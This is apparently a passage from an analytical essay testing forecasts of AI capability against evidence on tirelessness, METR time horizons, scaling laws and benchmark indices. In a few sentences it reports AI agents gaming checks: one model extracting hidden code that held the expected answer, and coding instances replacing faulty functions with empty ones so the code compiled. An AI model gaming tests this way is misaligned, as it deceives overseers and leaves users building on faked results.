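| Knowledge that outlives individuals | Human culture | Every generation has to study it again |
| Moving to another body | None | |

Bacteria come closest to swapping files. One cell can pass another a small ring of DNA with a gene for antibiotic resistance, sometimes across species, and the recipient gains the resistance without evolving it. Many bacteria can also store fragments of a virus's DNA in their own genomes after an infection. Their descendants inherit these fragments, which a parent acquired during its life, and can use them to recognise the virus. This works because the information is already in DNA. An animal that learns where to find water stores the memory in its synapses, and no known mechanism writes that memory into its genes in a form its young could use.

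An insect colony resembles what AI Impacts calls a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with the same goal. Ants and honeybees avoid many of the conflicts that trouble human organisations because most workers depend on the colony's success and don't breed. A honeybee can also use a dance to tell others the direction and distance of flowers. But the dance conveys little information, and the other bees still have to fly there and learn what the flowers look like.

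Human culture is the most important parallel, because it already gives people some of what digital systems have. A printed book is a nearly exact copy of what its author wrote, and it can be read centuries later. Companies outlive their founders and train new staff from manuals. Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in human abilities to culture and the division of labour, since brains have changed little. But culture can't copy the contents of a book directly into a reader's head. Every doctor has to study medicine from the beginning, and each generation loses some of what the last one knew.

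A digital system could copy its learned skills exactly, merge what separate copies have learned, stop and restart at will, and move to new hardware. No known organism can do all four, and these abilities reinforce one another. If an instance could spend a month mastering a company's accounts, its operator could copy it to thirty offices, pause most of the copies when work was slack, and restore any that went wrong. Current systems don't yet learn reliably after release, so operators can do only a limited version of this by copying notes and instructions.

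In this respect, the claim that nothing in biology resembles digital systems is correct, but it doesn't follow that such systems will be far more capable than people. Users have been able to copy, pause and move spreadsheet programs for decades, and a thousand copies of a spreadsheet still can't run a company. These properties multiply whatever capability a system has, so their value depends on how capable a single instance becomes.

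## Would a digital system be tireless?

"Tireless" in the forecast can mean several things. Software can already run day and night. Keeping the quality of its work constant over that time is harder, and finishing a job that would take a person weeks, without help, is harder still.

### What tiredness does to people

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth described an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and had to notice its rare double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second, though the task was no harder.

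Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2003 that adults who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks performed as badly on some tests as people who had stayed awake for up to two nights. The short sleepers rated themselves as only slightly sleepy, so they seem not to have noticed how impaired they were. A person who gives up sleep to work more therefore gets less done in the extra hours than a rested person would.

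### From 1,800 hours to 8,760

A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays, so running continuously gives a system about 4.9 times the hours. If it also works twice as fast as a person at the same quality, it produces about 9.7 times as much in a year. Twice the speed is not a demanding assumption. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. (An *agent* here is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, until it finishes or gives up.)

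The words "on the tasks they complete" matter, because failed work doesn't count towards output. If $s$ is the system's speed relative to a person and $q$ is the share of its work that is usable, relative to a person's share, the yearly multiple is

$$R=\frac{8760}{1800}\times s\times q.$$

With $s=2$ and $q=0.5$, the multiple falls from 9.7 to 4.9, even before anyone spends time finding out which half is usable.

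The need for human checking can limit how much of a tireless system's work gets used. If checking a piece of work takes a person a quarter as long as doing it, that person can approve at most four times as much as they could have produced alone. Once they reach that limit, running the system overnight only adds to the backlog of unchecked work.

The system also loses hours waiting for answers. Suppose it can work for four hours before it needs a decision from a colleague, who is available eight hours a day on 225 days a year. The system runs through the colleague's day and four hours of the evening, then waits until the next working morning. It runs for 2,700 hours a year, only 1.5 times as long as the colleague, so if it works twice as fast, it produces three times as much. It could switch to other jobs while it waits, but only if somebody has prepared enough of them.

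### Does the quality hold?

A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a new instance works equally well at any hour. But an instance in the middle of a long job works from a growing record of what it has read and written, which can contain mistakes, abandoned plans and details that no longer matter. When the record exceeds the length the model can accept, software has to cut or summarise it.

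In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues isolated this problem by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that they only had to carry out many simple steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and fell further when the record contained the model's own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer greatly reduced it.

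From the outside this looks like tiredness, but unlike with a person, an operator can remedy it by starting a new instance with a short summary of the work so far. The old mistakes don't influence the new instance, but it lacks everything the summary leaves out.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on whether systems can finish long tasks. They measure a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can run for two hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

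Each agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

$T_{50}$, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 0.8. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for an employer than random failure, because people can learn which tasks to do themselves.

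METR also doesn't count a job as a long task if it splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the previous ones.

### Why 80% is so much harder than 50%

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task requires. Its chance of success then halves with each additional $T_{50}$:

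$$P(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$T_{80}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50}\approx 0.32\,T_{50}.$$

Three stretches that each have an 80% chance of success have a 51% chance together, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given the noise.

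Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, fits much less well. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. It could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but it still failed about one in five of those that take half an hour.

One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows this, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

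$$P(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

If $k$ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's model. If $k$ is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate because of these findings.

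With $k=0.6$, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon. A ratio of 0.09 would require $k$ to be about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other models. Ord had expected a value closer to the human one and was puzzled by the result. He suggested there may be too little data on any one model.

Hamilton's evidence doesn't establish his conclusion that agents don't accumulate errors, because his curves relate success to the length of different tasks and don't track when an attempt went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in his first essay. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have one of 100 hours. The combined 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The agent's risk of failure never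 falls as it works on a task in this example, but it fails early on the tasks it is bad at. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real agents partly behave this way.

The tasks may also distort the ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, a slight change in an agent's ability can move its 80% horizon by many minutes, and Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of that range. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore evidence of a reliability problem, but a poor measure of its size.

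The choice of curve matters most at the level of reliability employers usually want. The table shows three curves for an imaginary system with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.2 hours | 91 minutes | 9 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, $\beta=1$ | 2.5 hours | 67 minutes | 6 minutes | 20% |
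| Falling risk, $k=0.6$ | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |

Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, so nobody knows whether such a system would be 99% reliable for six minutes or for half a minute. He estimates that METR, which has 228 tasks, would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 to distinguish the curves at very low failure rates.

People also become less reliable on longer tasks. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, according to Ord's reading of its graph. If their risk of failure had stayed constant, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that they may have been better at recovering from mistakes, or that the pattern may arise because the graph combines people of different abilities.

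### The latest horizons

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. There are too few tasks of that length to estimate the curve reliably. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

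The June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 11.3 hours counting cheating as failure, 71 hours excluding those attempts, and more than 270 hours counting cheating as success. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

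Cheating matters in a tireless agent because nobody watches most of what it does overnight. An agent that gets stuck loses a night's work, but if it fakes a passing test, its users may also waste time building on the result.

The times humans take on the tasks add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

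Direct comparisons between agents and people are even more sensitive to assumptions. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates that people start to outperform Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks 444 billion minutes long, or about 845,000 years. The estimate drops to 36 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The post warns against reading much into the larger number and sensibly concludes that METR needs better data on human performance.

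METR updated its tests again on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Working longer helps little with tasks like these, because an agent that can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one can't determine what to improve or when to stop.

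### Real work at AI companies

Horizons look much shorter on the requests that researchers at AI companies make than on METR's tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data from late 2026 to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks at four hours.

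Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's professionals are new to each task. An employee who knows the code may finish several times sooner, so the same work counts as shorter inside a company. Naam accepts that this could account for up to a factor of ten, but he finds gaps of 33 and 41 times when he compares the companies' results with horizons extrapolated from general capability scores. Those extrapolations are uncertain, and his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

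Real requests are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test. Naam is therefore probably right that METR's horizons overstate how long an agent can be left alone in an ordinary job, though it is unclear by how much.

### Eleven days on one program

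Automatic checks can make an agent's persistence much more useful on long jobs. An agent that gets each stage of a ten-stage project right half the time will almost never get all ten right without checks. If a test reliably detects each failure, the agent can repeat each stage until it passes, and will finish the project after an average of 20 attempts across all the stages.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using this approach in May 2026 to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Instances of Claude converted the original 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 instances running at the peak. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

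He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, so the writer's reasoning couldn't influence them. Another instance then made the corrections.

The first attempt to compile the translated code produced about 16,000 errors, which the software divided among the 64 instances. Later, the instances worked through failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once it passed Bun's existing tests on every platform. He gives totals for three platforms, each with more than a million individual checks.

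The project was tireless in that the instances kept working at night, saving 306 sets of changes between two and three in the morning on 6 May. But it needed human help. About two minutes into the main translation, instances began undoing one another's work. Later, some took the instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace faulty functions with empty ones. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner monitored the work on most of the 11 days and rewrote the instructions when something went wrong.

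On Sumner's estimate, the project finished about 33 times sooner than three engineers would have, because many instances worked at once and didn't stop at night. Sixty-four instances running around the clock for 11 days amount to at most 16,900 instance-hours, while three engineers working for a year put in about 5,400 hours. By that estimate, the project used up to three instance-hours for every engineer-hour it replaced, partly because so many instances were checking others. If all 64 ran throughout, a single instance achieved less per hour than an engineer.

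Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and people tend to write about projects that succeed. Still, there is outside evidence that the Rust version works. The programmer Simon Willison found an unreleased version of Bun inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

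Rewriting Bun was an unusually suitable job. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and instances could do much of the work by translating files separately. By METR's definition, much of the job was a set of short tasks rather than one long one. If the instances had been building a new product with no tests and uncertain customers, they would have had far less to check their work against.

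### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the six months to July 2026, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure doesn't include tasks on which an agent failed despite help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded those it was unsure about.

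By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours of running time, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher, though many researchers actually run several at once during the day. The figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve, and high-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

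METR found a similar division of labour at Anthropic in an 11-week investigation published in November. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the research, and most of the benefit came from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

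## What do forecasts of growing capability rest on?

People still direct even the most automated AI research, so a forecast of systems ten times as capable as a person depends on further growth in capability. Forecasters usually expect this growth because companies spend more on chips every year, each dollar buys more computing than it did the year before, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing. *Effective compute* is the amount of computing multiplied by these gains from algorithms, and forecasters assume that more of it will produce more capable systems. Spending, chips and algorithms all have fairly long records, but it is much harder to measure how much capability increases with effective compute.

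### From money to effective compute

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year for one. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which means that developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same performance. Together the rates give

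$$1.5\times 2.5\times 3=11.25,$$

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 to be cautious. Chips and spending alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computing behind the largest training runs.

| What grows | Growth a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times |
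| All three | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |
| All three, rounded down | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Chips and algorithms only | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times |
| Chips and algorithms only, rounded down | 4 times | 1 million times |

Small errors in the yearly rates compound into very large ones over a decade. If all three rates were a fifth lower, effective compute would grow about 40 million times in ten years, which is 800 times less than at the full rates. The rates could also be too low. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms comes from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computing it took to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. A more recent estimate across many tests is sixfold, which would raise the yearly growth in effective compute to 22.5 times and make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. Genewein and colleagues think their tenfold rate is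 at the lower end of published estimates, but they warn that all three rates are uncertain, though the hardware rate is perhaps the least so.

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less compute developers now need to reproduce an old result. Forecasters who multiply computing power by that gain to get "effective compute" are assuming that the same techniques save as much on the largest new models, but some techniques may help much more at one scale than at another.

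Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. A company that spends $10 billion this year would have to spend about $95 trillion ten years from now, which is most of the world's current yearly output. If spending stayed at today's level, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by at least 4 a year. At that rate, it would grow about a millionfold in ten years, rather than the six it takes at the tenfold rate. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and less than $1,000 after ten. The cost of translating Bun would fall from $165,000 to about 16 cents after ten years.

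This is probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they would have less new hardware to run them on. It also describes the falling price of work that systems can already do. Whether the best systems improve depends on how developers use the extra effective compute. Training larger models or letting a model reason for longer may make one instance more capable, while running more instances of the same model increases only total output.

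Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, is also willing to extend current trends to 2030 but considers later projections increasingly uncertain, because the world of 2035 will depend on what happens in 2030.

### From computing to usefulness

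The clearest evidence that more computing makes better models comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its *loss* is its average error at this. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with a floor in 2022. If developers divide the computing well between a larger model and more text, their results imply roughly

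$$L(C)=E+k\,C^{-0.15}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C is the amount of computing used for training and $k$ is a constant. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. Ten times as much computing multiplies the rest of the loss by $10^{-0.15}$, or about 0.7.

For the main model that Hoffmann's team trained, the formula gives a floor of 1.69 and a remainder of about 0.25. Ten times the computing would have reduced the loss from 1.94 to 1.87, and the model would typically have given the correct next token a 15.5% chance instead of 14.4%.

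It's hard to guess from such a change in loss whether the larger model could do a job that the smaller one couldn't. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an answer is right, and a new model gives the correct token a 90% chance instead of 10%. Its answers go from mostly wrong to mostly right, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002. Slightly better guesses at punctuation could lower the loss by just as much without making the model more useful.

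A model's usefulness can also rise suddenly while its errors fall steadily. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish a job with 100 steps. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Each improvement removes nine-tenths of the errors. Going from 0% to 90% per step also removes nine-tenths of them, but leaves the model useless for the job.

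Developers also improve models after training them to predict text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its V3 and R1 models on the same base, but trained R1 much more heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises solving problems and is rewarded for right answers. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140. The seven-point difference is about half a year's progress at recent rates, and a scaling law for text prediction wouldn't have shown it.

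Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws have worked very well over limited ranges, though some simple ones have broken down. They do not settle how much a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute will increase capability. Capability will rise by one step a year if each equal step needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, but it will rise tenfold a year if it is proportional to effective compute.

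### Forecasts based on the brain

A scaling law doesn't show how much computing human-level capability requires. Earlier forecasters estimated that amount from the brain, the only working example they had.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec estimated that matching the whole human brain would take ten trillion operations a second. He started from the retina, estimating that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does, and multiplied by 10,000. He also expected computing to keep improving a thousandfold every twenty years, or about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the rate Genewein and colleagues use. Hardware reached that speed well within his fifty years. By 2020, a graphics card that cost about $700 did roughly 30 trillion operations a second.

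His timetable for robots has been much less accurate. He predicted general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile for 2000 to 2010, and for 2010 to 2020 he predicted robots that learned like mammals, which he thought might become the largest industry on earth. Neither prediction came true. He expected robots to reason like people only in the 2030s, after they had mastered seeing and moving, but language models were proving theorems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

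In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and $1,000 of hardware to reach it by about 2020. A supercomputer reached it in 2011, but in 2020, $1,000 of graphics hardware was still more than 200 times too slow at ordinary precision. His best-known prediction, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, is still open.

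In 2020, Joe Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared several ways of estimating the brain's computation. One method counts signals between neurons. The brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If it takes 1 to 100 operations to reproduce a signal's effect, the brain does the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave a less than 10% chance that it would take more than $10^{21}$.

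A single Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, does about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the precision AI models use, and nobody has made one do everything a person can. Carlsmith could still be right, because he set no date and stressed that the right software might be very hard to create. If he is, a shortage of hardware is no longer the main reason human-level AI doesn't exist.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Her starting points ranged from about $10^{24}$ operations, which a brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs in about 30 years, to about $10^{41}$, her estimate for the whole of evolution. Weighing six such *biological anchors*, she put the chance that somebody could afford to train such a model at 50% by about 2050. In 2022 she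 moved that date to about 2040.

Developers passed $10^{24}$ operations in 2022 without producing such a model. This counts against the lowest anchor if we take it literally, but Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only about 5%. Her assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years now looks more doubtful. That rate gives a 10- to 32-fold gain over a decade, compared with 59,000-fold at Genewein and colleagues' rate. The gap affects the forecast date as much as an error of at least 1,800-fold in the estimate of the brain's computing power.

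### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters now mostly extrapolate test results instead. Epoch AI introduced its index in October 2025 because leading models were getting close to the maximum on individual benchmarks, as researchers call standard sets of test questions or tasks. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four results for each model. It assigns every model a capability $c$ and every benchmark a difficulty $d$, so that the model's expected score is about

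$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}},$$

where $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took several benchmarks link them together, so the index can compare two models that have never taken the same test.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't write out their reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated a rise of 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Data from before 2023 are very uncertain, but both analyses show a clear acceleration.

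The trend also passed a small test. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to early September, the trend gives 165.3, very close to Astra's score. For mid-November, it gives 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

Ratios of these scores mean nothing, because the formula uses only the difference $c-d$. We could subtract 126 from every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty without changing any predicted result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would fall from 130 to 4, and Astra's from 166 to 40. Astra would then seem ten times as capable as Sonnet instead of 1.3 times, though neither model had changed.

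Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say whether AI is speeding up, we would need a scale on which each point always meant the same amount of improvement, as each degree always means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property, because a small gain on a benchmark may be a large gain in what people can do with the model, or the reverse.

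Lewis seems right about capability in general. Within the index, a given gap does imply a given change in the odds of success on a particular benchmark, but the odds of passing a maths test are different from the odds of doing a job. The single number also doesn't show differences between subjects. Lee reports that Astra leads in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

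For the same reason, the index can't show whether capability grows linearly or exponentially. Its best score has risen in a nearly straight line over the same years that time horizons have grown exponentially. Both measures cover many of the same models, so the difference comes mainly from the units.

Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on the company's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. It also warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

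METR's figure includes unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. In Epoch AI's scores for public models, the measured pace depends heavily on the end point chosen. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The rate after that was 22 points a year if measured to Claude Fable 5, but only 16 if measured to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days before Fable 5. Some of the rise to Fable 5 was Anthropic catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the best model of its time and Fable 5 was the best of its own.

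### How fast time horizons double

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's early estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months. After METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. A tenfold rise in time horizons takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, doublings.

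| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | about 10 months | 1.5 million times |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 13 months | 33,000 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 23 months | 380 times |

These rates give results that differ by a factor of five after one year and about 4,000 after five years, so a long-range forecast depends heavily on which rate the forecaster picks.

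Part of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. They lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimated horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, though the models had not changed. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

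By contrast, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of a reanalysis, even though the horizons were much less certain. The two results are compatible because ErnestScribbler varied the human times for the same tasks. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing how fast horizons grow, but errors that affect long tasks more than short ones can change that rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

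*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the spending on computing. For example, if a company raised reinforcement learning from 1% of its training budget to 50%, it would get a 50-fold increase without a larger budget. After that, the share could at most double, and further growth would require a larger budget. It is too early to say whether the slowdown has happened. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues.

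A system with ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as capable. METR's curve with $\beta=1$ gives a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths before and after its horizon grows from one hour to ten.

| Length of task | Success with a one-hour horizon | Success with a ten-hour horizon | How many times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
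| 10 hours | 9% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100 hours | 1% | 9% | 9.2 |

An employer whose jobs all take six minutes would hardly notice the improvement. One with 100-hour projects would get nine times as many successes, but 91% of attempts would still fail. A ten-hour task is also not ten times as hard as a one-hour task. It may need the same skills for longer, or an idea that most people would never have. A system with quite ordinary abilities can even have an infinite horizon, because if it failed a tenth of all tasks regardless of length, its success rate would never fall to 50%.

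### From tests to work

METR's benchmark may be the best available measure for forecasting AI, but it could still be a poor guide to ordinary work. Many people treat METR's chart as the best single guide to the future of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

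Benchmarks are easiest to build from tasks whose results software can check, and Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Training methods favour the same tasks. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Benchmark scores are therefore likely to rise fastest on the work that is easiest to train for.

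Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score, and faulty questions can lower that maximum. In 2024, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, contained errors. A model that knew every correct answer would probably be marked wrong on many of these questions, so a gap between two models that both score above 90% may reflect the errors more than a difference in ability. Combining dozens of benchmarks, as Epoch AI does, reduces the effect of any one faulty test, but not of weaknesses that most of the tests share, such as a bias toward questions whose answers are easy to check.

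The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since succeeded on 15.8%. Newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models account for only part of the sixfold rise.

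These results also show that the Epoch index tracks paid work only loosely. Fable 5 scores less than five points above Claude Opus 4.8 on the index, or about four months' progress at recent rates, but it completed nearly twice as many projects (15.8% against 8.3%). GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 but completed fewer projects (6.3%). Someone who extrapolates index scores accurately could therefore still greatly overestimate or underestimate how much freelance work AI systems can take over.

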